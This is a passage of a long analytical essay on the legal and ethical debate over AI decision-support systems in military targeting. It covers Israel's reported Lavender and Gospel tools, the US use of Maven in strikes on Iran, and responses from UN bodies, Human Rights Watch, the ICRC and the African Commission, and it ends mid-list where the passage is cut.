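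The evidence for the Gospel is firmer because the military has spoken about it openly. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military said the system helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza.

Reports about Lavender rest on fewer witnesses than the number of outlets suggests. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the two outlets' articles rest on the same testimony. SiliconANGLE (2024) wrote that the Guardian had confirmed the use of the software after also speaking to the sources. The Guardian's judgment that the officers are credible adds some support, but much less than testimony from other officers would.

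Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024), released on 10 September, covers Lavender, the Gospel, "Where's Daddy?" and a fourth tool that uses mobile phone data to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. It draws on statements by Israeli officials, material the military had published, media reports and interviews. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found operational data, apparently left by mistake, in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The data related to monitoring people's movements and projecting civilian harm from attacks, and included the surnames of the largest extended families in each block.

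This find is good evidence that the army used software to estimate civilian harm, but not of how anyone approved a target. Human Rights Watch wrote that it could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. It had sent the military detailed questions on 13 May and had received no answer by September. The claim that reviewers approved targets based on a male voice therefore still depended on Abraham's sources.

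### The legal charges

Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, responded almost at once to the reported allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. In a post reported on 4 April 2024 in Dawn's *Israel could be committing war crimes of ‘disproportionate attacks’ with AI system* (2024), he wrote that, "if true", many Israeli strikes would constitute the war crime of launching disproportionate attacks.

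This charge hardly depends on AI. An attack that kills 20 civilians to reach one junior fighter is no more proportionate if analysts spent a week confirming who he was. The charge does depend on how commanders used the allowance of 20 civilian deaths. Some of the strikes might have been lawful if 20 was a ceiling and somebody still weighed each case below it. But the officers described it as an entitlement, and if that is right, nobody applied the proportionality rule at all. The IDF insists that its commanders assessed every strike individually, so Saul's "if true" leaves the main factual dispute open.

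A fixed allowance for civilian deaths would also matter in a criminal case. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes a disproportionate attack a war crime only when the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. An officer who approved a target in 20 seconds might argue that he did not know who lived in the house. That argument would be weaker if his superiors had told him in advance how many civilians he could kill.

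Saul later dropped the condition. In December, according to UN Geneva's *OHCHR Press Conference* (2024), he listed disproportionate attacks, along with deliberate attacks on civilians and starvation, among extreme violations that he called well documented.

The fuller response came on 15 April 2024 in a statement that the UN published for five special rapporteurs:

- Balakrishnan Rajagopal, on the right to adequate housing;
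- Francesca Albanese, on the Palestinian territory occupied since 1967;
- Reem Alsalem, on violence against women and girls;
- Michael Fakhri, on the right to food;
- Paula Gaviria Betancur, on the human rights of internally displaced persons.

The special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, whose post Heyns held when he wrote his 2013 report on autonomous weapons, is not on the list.

The statement is mostly about the destruction of homes and cites AI as part of the explanation. The experts wrote that, "if proven true", the revelations about the three systems, combined with "lowered human due diligence" to avoid or minimize civilian casualties, help explain the death toll and the destruction. They attached no such condition to their gravest charges, which were that the systematic destruction of housing and infrastructure was a crime against humanity and that it also involved war crimes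 and acts of genocide. They inferred these from the scale of the damage, Israeli officials' statements and an earlier report by Albanese, so most of the statement's case does not depend on what Abraham's sources said about Lavender.

In international law, "due diligence" usually means the effort a state must make to prevent harm. Additional Protocol I's rules on attacks do not use the term, and here it probably refers to precautions in attack. The experts did not specify whether "lowered" meant lower than Israel's practice in earlier wars or lower than the legal minimum. The difference matters because an army that started well above the minimum could lower its standards a long way and still comply with the law.

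The experts' sentence, like the ICRC's legal argument against rubber-stamping, is about civilians. In it, the experts do not object on behalf of a real Hamas fighter whom B. approved as a target just as carelessly.

The experts' causal claim is also weaker than it first appears. They noted that more than 15,000 deaths occurred in the first six weeks, when the army seemed to have relied largely on AI to select targets. But by Abraham's account, officers received general permission to adopt Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, so the rapid approval of its targets cannot explain the earlier deaths, though the Gospel might explain some of them. The experts also described the dead as civilians, whereas Abraham gives a similar figure, from Gaza's health ministry, for all the Palestinians killed.

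The officers described other policies that would have killed many people whatever the source of the target list: attacks on family homes at night, unguided bombs and a high allowance for civilian deaths. The experts condemned the first two in the same statement, and their phrase "contribute to explaining" is modest enough to allow for all three. But it doesn't separate deaths caused by poor review from deaths caused by a policy that careful reviewers would also have followed.

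### How the caveats disappeared

The UN Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices went further on similar evidence. The committee consists of three member states, Malaysia, Senegal and Sri Lanka, though headlines referred to UN experts. The General Assembly set it up in 1968, and Israel has never given it access to the occupied territories. The UN's *Report of the Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices* (2024), dated 20 September, devotes one paragraph to AI.

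In that paragraph, the committee cited "credible media reports" that the Israeli military had lowered its criteria for selecting targets and accepted a higher ratio of civilian to combatant deaths. It wrote that AI had "purportedly" sped up decisions until soldiers were "reportedly" authorizing strikes within seconds. Two sentences later it concluded, without qualification, that this approach "systematically disregards" Israel's duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take adequate safeguards.

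The committee's wording about seconds also goes a little beyond what B. said. The 20 seconds he described were for approving a target, and the examination of civilian harm came later. A reader of the committee's version could reasonably think that a soldier made the entire decision to bomb a house in that time.

The report published on 14 November omitted the remaining qualifications about human review. In a UN (2024) press release, the committee said that AI-assisted targeting "with minimal human oversight", combined with heavy bombs, underscored Israel's disregard of the same duties. By 2025 the committee was "extremely concerned" about AI and surveillance technologies that had "proved to be key contributing factors" in the number of civilian casualties. The UN's *Report of the Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices* (2025) cites extensive reporting by civil society, including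 the Palestinian Return Centre's *Algorithms of death*, but describes no new evidence about how analysts approved targets.

The committee had a reasonable excuse for relying on the press in 2024, since Israel did not answer its requests for cooperation. Credible media reports justify concern and a demand for records, but they are not enough to establish that an army systematically broke the law in how it used a computer program, even if the evidence about the bombing in general is strong.

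The committee quoted one independent UN source in its paragraph on AI. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had said that Israel appeared to have consistently violated the requirement to choose means and methods of warfare that avoid or minimize civilian harm. But UN News' *Laws of war likely ‘consistently violated’ in Israeli strikes on Gaza* reported that his remark accompanied findings on the use of very heavy bombs between October and December 2023. The remark supports the committee's complaint about explosive weapons but has little bearing on how long anyone spent reviewing a target's file.

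The committee's press release usefully treats minimal oversight as itself evidence that Israel disregarded its legal duties, whereas the April statement cited poor human review to help explain the deaths. This is closer to the ICRC's position that an officer who relies on one system's output is unlikely to meet her obligation to assess an attack. In principle, it would also let someone criticize a review process without first counting the deaths.

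### From the reviewer to the supplier

By 2025, the UN experts had turned to the companies whose technology the army uses. In a report to the Human Rights Council (UN, 2025; official version issued 2 July), Albanese argued that ending what she called genocide required holding the private sector and its executives accountable.

Albanese distinguished between the army's targeting systems and the commercial products that help it run them. Computer Weekly, summarizing her findings, described cloud platforms as underpinning Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?". Middle East Eye quoted her as finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that Palantir, an American data analytics company, had provided predictive policing technology, military software infrastructure and its Artificial Intelligence Platform. She wrote that this platform integrates battlefield data in real time "for automated decision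 making".

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than proof. In a letter of 22 May, Palantir (2025) had already objected to language it thought would associate it with target identification. It wrote that it had not provided the technology for Lavender or the Gospel and was not involved with them. This denial and the sentence that Middle East Eye quoted could both be accurate, because the sentence does not include a claim that Palantir provided that technology. An army could combine its data on one company's platform and score people with a program it wrote itself.

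The phrase "automated decision making" does not address the most important issue for human review. B. did approve targets, and Holland Michel, who wrote the study the ICRC commissioned, would count each approval as a human decision. This omission matters little to a claim of complicity. Slow approval by an analyst does not make an unlawful attack lawful, and a supplier's responsibility depends mainly on whether its product assisted unlawful attacks and what the company knew about them.

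The Special Committee also turned to the role of companies. In 2024 it asked states to hold companies accountable for complicity through the supply of AI, among other things. Its 2025 report noted that an IDF official had publicly confirmed at an August 2024 conference that the army used companies' cloud storage and AI services to assist its operations. The official's statement is better evidence than an anonymous interview, but it concerns only who supplies the computing. The committee thought the companies' possible complicity might need further scrutiny and suggested that businesses consider disengaging from their agreements with the Israeli military. The report's section on AI did not mention the analyst or the 20 seconds again.

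### Where dignity appears

The word "dignity" does not occur in the April 2024 statement. The five rapporteurs came closest to the idea when they described what Palestinians lost with their homes, including memories, hopes and the ability to realize other rights. In that passage they described harm to survivors, but did not argue that the army wronged a man by the way it decided to kill him.

Saul's post was about proportionality. The Special Committee mentioned dignity in 2024, but in the paragraph after the one on AI. There it cited a special rapporteur's complaint that Israel had repeatedly driven displaced people from their homes with no regard for their rights to life, dignity, liberty and security. The committee also called for accountability for Israeli officials' "dehumanizing language", but that criticism concerned what people said, not software that scores human beings. Its 2025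 section on AI does not mention dignity either.

*Lavender Unveiled* (2024) had raised the dignity argument three days before the rapporteurs' statement. It appeared on Opinio Juris, the law blog that also compared the officers' and the army's accounts, and its subtitle refers to the "oblivion of human dignity" in Israel's war policy. The post criticizes supervisors for checking a target's gender instead of assessing whether he was a legitimate target. The duty to verify targets already supports that criticism without any appeal to dignity.

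Abraham's interviews would support the dignity objection better. One source had nicknamed low-ranking targets "garbage targets". Another, C., said the army did not want to waste expensive bombs on "unimportant people". B. said of the men Lavender had marked that "we didn't go through them one by one". Under Heyns's argument, somebody must consider whether killing each man is necessary, and by B.'s account nobody did. The objection would apply even to the men Lavender had classified correctly.

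The experts may have had good reasons not to make an argument about dignity. Their mandates covered housing, food, displacement and similar subjects. War crimes are also a more serious accusation against a government than an affront to dignity, and one that prosecutors can use. With so many civilians dead, an argument that also defended the dignity of Hamas fighters would probably have seemed like a distraction, and would have been easy for Israel's supporters to ridicule.

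### What they ask of the reviewer

The five rapporteurs asked for reparations and for states that had supported the war to accept responsibility. They did not tell armies how to review targets nominated by a machine. Their phrase "lowered human due diligence" suggests that they wanted more due diligence, but does not indicate how much.

In 2024 the Special Committee asked Israel to immediately review its military procedures and ensure that soldiers "are not effectively ordered to commit human rights violations". The second request is broadly consistent with the officers' account that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. The committee criticized the lack of "adequate safeguards" without defining them, and its phrase "minimal human oversight" describes only what it considered too little.

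Human Rights Watch, which is not a UN body, was more specific. It wrote that nobody should make a targeting decision based solely on a machine-learning tool's recommendation, and that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on such a recommendation "without sufficient scrutiny or additional information" and harmed civilians as a result. The ban on sole reliance has the same weakness as the ICRC's version, because B. could say he relied on both Lavender and a voice.

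The word "or" is also an odd choice. Human Rights Watch argued that it is technically impossible to scrutinize how Lavender and the Gospel develop their criteria. If so, only the additional information, such as whether the man still had the phone, would help a reviewer.

None of the three sets a minimum time for a review or lists what the reviewer must check. The IDF's standard, the most detailed in the dispute, requires an analyst to examine the target independently and verify that he meets the definitions in international law and the army's further restrictions. Somebody must then assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of striking that target. The IDF's standard also sets no minimum time, but checking that a man has a male voice does not verify that he belongs to an armed group.

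The UN experts could therefore have held Israel to its own rule, that analysts must independently examine nominations, without proposing a new one. The officers' accounts, if true, mean that the army departed from this rule for thousands of people. If the IDF did follow it, it should have records of the examinations, including the evidence analysts consulted and the nominations they rejected. Those records would be a good starting point for the impartial investigations into the use of the tools that Human Rights Watch called for.

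## The Human Rights Council's study and the African Commission

In resolution 51/22, of 7 October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee of 18 independent experts to study new and emerging military technologies. The request was broad enough that the experts could examine software that advises soldiers as well as weapons that attack by themselves.

### From dignity to human decisions

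On 30 September 2022, Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay tabled the draft resolution *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* at the UN Human Rights Council. None of them was a Council member at the time. In the seventh paragraph of the preamble, the sponsors wrote that human rights derive from "the inherent dignity of the human person". "In this regard", they stressed "the importance of human decision-making over the use of force" and the need for the human element to remain central. They revised this paragraph orally before the Council adopted the resolution. The US delegate's comments that day suggest that the part about the human element stayed in the text.

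The draft doesn't explain why dignity requires human decisions, but Austria's delegate gave a reason when she introduced the text. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 42nd meeting* (2022), she said that algorithms cannot make ethical choices or comprehend the value of human life, and that these technologies could therefore affect the dignity on which all human rights rest. Heyns had instead based his argument on what the target is owed.

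Her argument is harder to apply to an AI-DSS, because the officer who approves the target can comprehend the value of a life. But if the officer approves the target's file in a few seconds without thinking about him, nobody has considered the value of his life, and the Austrian complaint applies almost as well as it does to an autonomous weapon. A government could answer that the delegate was describing risks "in the absence of human control", and that an officer who is free to reject a target has control.

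Mexico's delegate said he would have preferred to keep a reference to "meaningful human control" in the seventh paragraph. The phrase was missing from the draft of 30 September, so the sponsors must have dropped it earlier in the negotiations. Pakistan's delegate deeply regretted that some delegations had opposed the concept.

The change of wording makes little difference for autonomous weapons, which would probably fail either standard because nobody decides on the individual strike. It matters more for an AI-DSS. B., the Israeli officer who told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, made a human decision in Holland Michel's broad sense of the term, but it is much more doubtful that he had meaningful control. The sponsors therefore gave up the word that would have been most useful for challenging rapid approval.

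The delegates also described dignity differently from the draft, perhaps without noticing. The draft treats it as the source of human rights, but Panama's delegate, speaking for the main sponsors, and Paraguay's delegate both called it a right. Dignity would give the person targeted a claim of his own only if it is a right.

### What the states agreed to

The Council adopted the resolution without a vote, which makes the agreement look broader than it was. Russia distanced itself from the consensus. Although no vote was held, France announced that it would abstain, as Geneva Centre's *Action on Draft Resolutions* (2022) also records. Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States joined the consensus but had reservations about the Council taking up the subject. The paragraph on dignity is in the preamble, and the operative part of the draft only asks for a study and keeps the matter on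 the Council's agenda.

The US delegate came closest to rejecting the dignity objection outright. He said that the "appropriate use of automation in the lawful use of force" raised no particular concerns about human dignity, human rights or IHL. He agreed that the human element was central to the use of force, but regarded this as a matter of warfare rather than a legal requirement. The ICRC, by contrast, holds that the law already requires people to make the legal assessments before an attack.

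Much of the American claim depends on the word "appropriate", since few people would object to an appropriate use of automation and the dispute is about which uses are appropriate. The delegate's main example was precision-guided weapons, which he said had let US forces strike military objectives with less risk to civilians. That may well be true, but a guidance system steers a bomb towards a target that somebody has already chosen, so the example is weak evidence about software that proposes the target.

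He also said that the United States knew of no evidence for two concerns in the draft's preamble, which says that automated decision-making may contribute to violations of human rights and IHL and that biased data may worsen discrimination. It was fair to ask for evidence in 2022. Since then, Israeli officers have described such violations to Abraham, though the Israeli army disputes much of their account. South Korea's delegate was more cautious than the American. He supported the study because, he said, the technology was changing too fast for anyone to grasp fully what it meant for dignity.

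### The Advisory Committee's study

The Committee assigned the drafting to a group of its members, with Javier Palummo of Uruguay as rapporteur. In February 2025 the Committee discussed a draft and asked the group to finalize it, according to the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its thirty-third session* (2025). The finished study, *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2025), is dated 14 July 2025, and the Council discussed it that September. The study draws on 22 replies to a questionnaire and ends with recommendations.

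The Committee looked at the whole life of a technology, from design and data collection to use and oversight (paragraph 3). It defined the military domain as the environment in which armed forces operate, together with defence-related activities, including those of security forces (paragraph 6). It noted that not every new military technology is a weapon and that many also have civilian uses. An AI-DSS falls within this scope, even if an army built it from commercial software.

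In paragraph 19 the Committee distinguished tools that use AI to support human decisions from autonomous systems, which can work with little or no human intervention. It added that an AI tool need not be autonomous and that an autonomous system need not use AI. An old landmine, for example, has no software. The Committee discussed AI as a tool under human oversight in paragraphs 19 to 24 and turned to autonomous weapons in paragraph 25.

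It mentioned dignity in both parts, and also in its introduction, but gave it a different role each time.

| Paragraph | Subject | Role of dignity | Does it cover AI-DSS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Algorithms that classify and target people | A principle that conflicts with reducing people to data | Yes, on its wording |
| 21 | Bias in military AI | A reason to give every person equal value | Yes |
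| 22 | Human oversight of targeting, detention and weapons | Something that states must respect, perhaps through human oversight | Yes, but as an open question |
| 26 | Autonomous weapons | One of the problems that these weapons raise | No |

In paragraph 8, the most important for machine-nominated targets, the Committee warned that relying on algorithms to classify and target people encourages a tendency to reduce human life to mere data. This weakens, or even excludes, the moral considerations that are part of human judgment. The Committee concluded that such dehumanization conflicts with several principles of human rights law, including the right to life and human dignity.

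The ICRC applied the complaint about data points to autonomous weapons, and two of its specialists applied it to detention, but the Advisory Committee's version isn't limited to either. An army that scores people by their phone contacts relies on an algorithm to classify them, even if an officer approves each strike. The word "weakens" also describes rapid approval better than "excludes" does, just as "impair" describes it better than "displace" in the ICRC's first recommendation.

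Paragraph 8 gives little support for this broader claim, however. It cites Heyns's 2017 article, which is about autonomous weapons. Heyns thought that the dignity problem does not arise where people keep meaningful control, so his article supports paragraph 8 only for systems that take such control away. A score on a screen need not do that, since an analyst could treat it as a lead and spend a week finding out who the man is. To apply Heyns's argument to an AI-DSS, the Committee would have had to say how much review is needed to keep the army from reducing the man to data, which it doesn't do in this paragraph.

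Its argument about bias in paragraph 21 is narrower but easier to defend. The Committee gave the example of a system that mistakes a disabled person's assistive device for a weapon, warned of racial and gender discrimination, and wrote that respect for dignity must guide AI throughout its life cycle so that everyone counts equally. A man with a crutch has a good complaint if the software puts him at greater risk than his neighbours. Fixing the error would largely resolve that complaint, but it would not answer the objection that nobody thought about him before approving his death.

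In the same paragraph the Committee accepted that AI may sometimes draw better conclusions than people, for instance under high pressure. The ICRC thinks people are especially likely to trust the machine too much under such pressure. Both could be right, because software might outperform a tired analyst on average while making her less likely to notice its mistakes. A hurried reviewer might then add very little to an accurate system, and someone interested only in accuracy might prefer to remove her. Dignity is one of the few reasons for keeping her that would still apply, but only if the army also lets her think.

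### A legal question left open

The Committee wrote in paragraph 22 that AI may limit people's oversight and their ability to exercise moral or legal judgment about its output. It described the main challenge as deciding whether, and how far, international law requires human oversight of targeting, detention and the use of weapons, while ensuring respect for human dignity. The Committee was therefore more cautious than the ICRC about what the law already requires, although it had made a broader claim about dignity a few pages earlier.

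Jensen thinks the law leaves open whether a person or a machine performs the analysis, so he could accept paragraph 22 as a description of the dispute. A commander defending rapid approval could also cite it to argue that he had no duty of oversight to breach. He would still have his duties under Article 57.

On this point, the Committee referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that all human beings have reason and conscience and should act towards one another "in a spirit of brotherhood". This is an unusual basis for a rule on targeting. The reference to reason and conscience is promising because it suggests that a person deciding whether another should die ought to use both. An officer who only listens for a male voice before moving on uses very little of either. The reference to brotherhood is a problem because it is hard to see how anyone could bomb an enemy in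 that spirit, so an argument from this article would seem to condemn careful strikes as well as careless ones.

The February draft put more emphasis on the person using the software. *HRC’s “think tank” holds its 33rd session from 17 to 21 February* (Raja, 2025) reported that the draft called for strict legal standards to ensure dignity, meaningful human control, transparency and accountability when armies deploy and use these technologies. The draft named automation bias and the loss of meaningful human control among the dangers.

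The finished study's passage on AI does not use the term "automation bias." The Committee kept the related concern that AI limits human judgment, and paragraph 9 still treats the degree of real human control as a main issue. But its examples there are autonomous weapons and other uncrewed armed systems, so the draft's wording better fits an analyst working at a screen.

In paragraph 23, the Committee also wrote that many AI systems work as black boxes, which makes it harder for victims to obtain an effective remedy, and that a clear chain of responsibility is necessary. If an army kills a man because of a score that nobody can explain, his family may be unable to show that the army made a mistake. They could blame the officer who approved the attack, but her approval wouldn't explain why the system chose him. Investigators would need to know what the officer saw and what else she checked.

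### Whether the Council should discuss it

India has objected to the Council's role since the beginning. Its delegate called the subject "extraneous to the mandate" of the Council in *General Comments by India on Consideration of the Resolution* (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, 2022). He wanted states to discuss it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a group of government experts already dealt with autonomous weapons. Poland worried that the resolution might undermine the group's work. Russia said that the Council had no competence in disarmament, that the draft's key terms had no agreed definitions, and that the resolution could create artificial barriers to military cooperation and trade in technology.

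The sponsors made some concessions. They met Russia's concerns about parts of the preamble, and Russia then withdrew three amendments. The draft had also told the Committee to take account of discussions about the applicable legal framework. The final text, as the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee quotes it, refers to discussions "within the United Nations system", which acknowledges the other forums more plainly. India nevertheless repeated its objection when the Committee presented the finished study. In its *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (2025), the Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, said that IHL, "not human rights law", governs the use of these technologies in the military domain.

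This overstates the law, because the right to life continues to apply in war. The United Kingdom and the United States made a more careful version of the argument. The British delegate wanted the Committee to keep human rights law and IHL distinct and to coordinate with the experts on autonomous weapons. The American delegate called IHL the specialized law that governs armed conflict and asked the Committee to let that principle inform its work. The two states have a good case on the decision to attack, because human rights law mostly refers back to IHL on that question.

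An AI-DSS affects people long before any attack. An army may collect the phone records of a whole city to find a few hundred fighters. Most of the people in the data are civilians whom it will never target, and IHL's rules on attack give them little protection against surveillance. The Committee wrote in paragraphs 12 and 13 that human rights law applies in peace and in war, and that states must respect privacy and equality when they design, develop and deploy these technologies. The campaign group Privacy International made a similar point in its submission to the Committee's study, *PI submission on human rights implications of new and emerging technologies*. It argued that protecting personal data is essential because many new military technologies depend on vast amounts of it.

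The sponsors' draft also encouraged firms that design, supply or sell military technology to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard that asks them to prevent and remedy the harm they contribute to. To follow them, a company selling scoring software to an army would have to ask what data the system uses and how analysts are likely to treat its scores. If it expected analysts to approve targets in seconds, it could change the interface or refuse the sale. IHL binds the parties to a conflict and provides much less guidance on what a software company should do in peacetime, years before the first strike.

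Making the CCW the only forum has another drawback that India did not address. The CCW's group of experts deals with lethal autonomous weapons, which do not include programs that leave the decision to an officer. If the Council had left the whole subject to that group, AI-DSS would have fallen outside the discussion. In 2025 India's delegate did mention that other processes were also considering regulation. This weakens both the complaint about a gap and India's own case for keeping the subject within the CCW.

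Human rights law may also offer a better way to judge an army's review process. In paragraph 16 the Committee wrote that due diligence requires states to adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance, and that it is a duty of conduct, not of result. If an army requires its analysts to examine each target independently, but its computer logs show that they spend a few seconds on each, it has adopted a rule and failed to enforce it. That looks like a breach even without proof that a particular strike killed the wrong person. An army that enforced its rule and still made an honest mistake would have a defence. The UN rapporteurs who complained of "lowered human due diligence" in Gaza could have used this test, although the Committee did not apply it to any army.

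### The African Commission's broader wording

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, took a position well before the Council did. In its General Comment 3 of 2015, on the right to life, it wrote that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be under meaningful human control.

The word "or" makes this sentence useful for assessing decision-support systems. Unlike the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, the sentence also appears to cover a machine that only selects targets. This could include a program that searches an entire population's data and produces a list of men to kill, even if pilots later carry out the strikes. An army would reply that the program only suggests names and that the officer selects the targets. That reply is convincing if the officer investigates the names and rejects a fair number,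 but much less so if the officer accepts nearly all of them at a glance.

The Commission did not explain how much control is meaningful, so its rule can cover an AI-DSS without settling whether 20 seconds is enough. It also said that states should consider using new weapons technologies in hostilities, such as remotely controlled aircraft, only if these better protect the right to life of the people affected. A targeting program may not count as a weapons technology. If it does, an army would have to show that the program makes people safer, which would be difficult if its main effect were to produce many more targets.

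These demands come from the right to life in Article 4 of the Charter. The Commission could have made a separate argument from the right to dignity in Article 5. A fighter's family might use that argument to claim that the army wronged him by approving his death without any thought. General Comment 3 does not develop such a claim.

In resolution 473 of 2021, the Commission went beyond weapons and asked states to keep AI and other new technologies with far-reaching consequences for people under meaningful human control. It listed dignity among the principles that their use should uphold, and committed itself to a study of AI, robotics and human rights in Africa. A program that helps an army choose whom to kill plainly has far-reaching consequences, so there is little need to argue about whether it selects targets or only recommends them. But the wording is so broad that the same standard covers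 medical and policing software, and it gives military lawyers very little guidance.

Israel and the United States are not parties to the African Charter, so the Commission has no authority over the armies whose targeting software has drawn most of the attention. African governments that buy similar systems will find the Commission harder to ignore. A government that let officers approve a machine's target list without reading it would have to explain how that amounts to meaningful control.

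## The strikes on Iran and the General Assembly's talks of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran that lasted until April. The United States, the world's largest military spender, used AI to help choose its targets. Until then, Gaza had been the main example in discussions of AI decision support.

### What the software did

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for diplomats, draws on the main public reports. US forces reportedly relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help select the munitions for them. Maven reportedly worked together with Claude, a large language model (a program trained on text that can answer questions and write summaries) made by the American company Anthropic. Human Rights Watch does not separate Claude's part in the targeting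 from Maven's, but says in general terms that armies use such models to search and summarize intelligence from several sources and to propose courses of action.

Unlike a score from Lavender, a summary can mislead by leaving out a report that contradicts it. For example, one intelligence report might place a command post in a certain building, and a later report might record that the unit had moved out. If a model summarizing both dropped the second, the analyst would read a clear statement that the building held a command post. She would find the mistake if she opened the two reports, but the summary is meant to save her from doing that. The ICRC asks reviewers to check a system's output against all other information reasonably available. If the summary already draws on that information, she may feel that somebody has already done this check.

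Press reports put the number of targets in the first 24 hours at over 1,000, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many teams can work at once and planners usually prepare the opening strikes of a campaign well in advance. To find out whether reviewers approved targets quickly, an investigator would need to know when the system nominated each target, who reviewed it, for how long and with what other evidence.

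Senior officials attributed much of the campaign's speed and scale to AI-enabled targeting, according to Human Rights Watch, and use of Maven surged over the same period, according to Defense Department figures. Officials have reasons to praise a system they have bought, and an air force with enough aircraft and a long target list can strike quickly without one. Still, the officials presented the speed as the result of a choice, which matters because Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse for skipping precautions.

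On 11 March US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, published an update from its commander. Human Rights Watch cites it as an American description of how AI helped to identify "potential targets" and speed up decisions. The word "potential" suggests that a person still had to decide. Military officials often add that a human makes the final decision, as the Israeli colonel did in his 2023 lecture. That assurance, if true, means that the system is not an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't establish whether the officer studied a file for an hour or approved it at a glance.

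Some critics blamed targeting errors and civilian deaths in Iran on over-reliance on AI. Human Rights Watch reports this claim without endorsing it. To prove it for a given strike, the critics would have to show that the software proposed the wrong target or underestimated the harm, and that a reviewer with more time or better sources would have caught the mistake. Otherwise the cause might be outdated intelligence that a human analyst would also have believed, or a commander's decision to accept the deaths. The UN rapporteurs faced the same difficulty when they tried to explain the death toll in Gaza.

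The dignity objection also applies less directly to the strikes on Iran. Lavender marked individuals, whereas a campaign against a state's armed forces probably aims mostly at bases, missile launchers and other objects. Heyns could accept an attack on a launcher, as he could the shelling of a trench, if somebody had chosen the target for a reason. His objection would be much stronger if the software proposed a particular officer and nobody considered whether killing him was necessary.

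Elyse Mosquini, speaking for the ICRC at the UN that June, asked for safeguards for human dignity as one item in a list, without giving an argument. Before the November conference on conventional weapons, the UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability, about whether machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires, and about armed groups and criminals obtaining autonomous weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). None of these concerns depends on dignity, and they are about autonomous weapons, so they are of limited use for judging what an American officer did with a target nomination from Maven.

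### From a request for views to three days in Geneva

The UN General Assembly had taken up military AI before the war. In resolution 79/239 of 2024, it asked the Secretary-General to gather views from states and others and to write a report. The ICRC sent him its sixteen recommendations in reply. His report, A/80/78 of 5 June 2025, covers military AI generally, not only autonomous weapons. The report could inform governments of such views but could not turn them into rules.

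Resolution 80/58 followed in December 2025. It recognizes that international law, including IHL and human rights law, applies to military AI, and provides for three days of informal talks in Geneva on the report's observations and conclusions. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta welcome this as an important development because multilateral talks had until recently dealt mostly with autonomous weapons, which are only a small part of what armies do with AI.

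The UN's disarmament office held the talks from 15 to 17 June 2026. The thirteen sessions covered topics ranging from the meaning of "AI in the military domain" to nuclear weapons, cyber operations and biological weapons. Joris and colleagues note that the organizers set aside a single hour for existing and emerging proposals on rules.

According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, many governments and campaigners argued that AI speeds up decisions in combat and leaves less time for informed human judgment, which raises the risk of unnecessary civilian deaths and unintended escalation. The ICRC had been making much the same argument about decision time since 2024.

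Participants disagreed about the remedy. Their suggestions included a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. The pledge comes closest to the dignity objection because it singles out the killing of human beings, but an army could sign it and keep its software simply by arguing that the software only informs the officer who makes the decision.

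Russia's representative adamantly opposed any binding measures, and the meeting reached no consensus. Klare reports that the United States did not attend, while Joris and colleagues write that the United States, Israel and most of the big technology companies in the sector did not actively participate. On either account, the delegates discussed the review of machine-nominated targets without hearing from the armies whose practice had prompted much of the concern. Those armies also hold the records that could show how long their reviewers take.

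In its 2025 submission, the ICRC emphasizes applying existing law more carefully, a position between Russia's and that of the campaigners who want a ban. A government could accept this position and keep every decision-support system it already has, so long as it changed how people use them. That makes the position easier to agree to, though a state could also agree to it and change very little.

The participants largely agreed to keep talking. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to think about next steps for the General Assembly. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) thought the talks could lead to a single, more permanent forum for military AI, but warned that the great powers' reluctance to make norms together would be an obstacle.

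### The call for a moratorium

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 civil society organizations, has called for an immediate moratorium on AI of any kind "as the basis for targeting decisions" and wants states to write the rules afterwards. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the coalition, joined the call. Both groups also want states to disclose at once what part AI plays in their use of force and how this affects civilians.

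"The basis" could mean the only basis, the main one, or any part of it. If it means the only basis, an army could carry on as before as long as its analysts also glanced at a drone feed. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* (2026) avoids this problem by calling for a moratorium on AI "for the use of force", including decision-support systems. It also asks companies to stop supplying such systems until there are rules and effective safeguards. But a moratorium this broad might also block a program that warns an officer about civilians near a target, which is the kind of tool the ICRC wants armies to consider building.

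Under the coalition's proposal, the moratorium would stay in place until states had ensured that:

- systems that contribute to the use of force do not rely on unreliable data or on data that somebody gathered in breach of human rights;
- people keep meaningful control over all systems in military operations, including their speed and scale, so that the systems stay "within the cognitive capacities of users";
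- armies do not automate life-and-death decisions "de facto", and always make decisions on the use of force in a deliberative and informed way;
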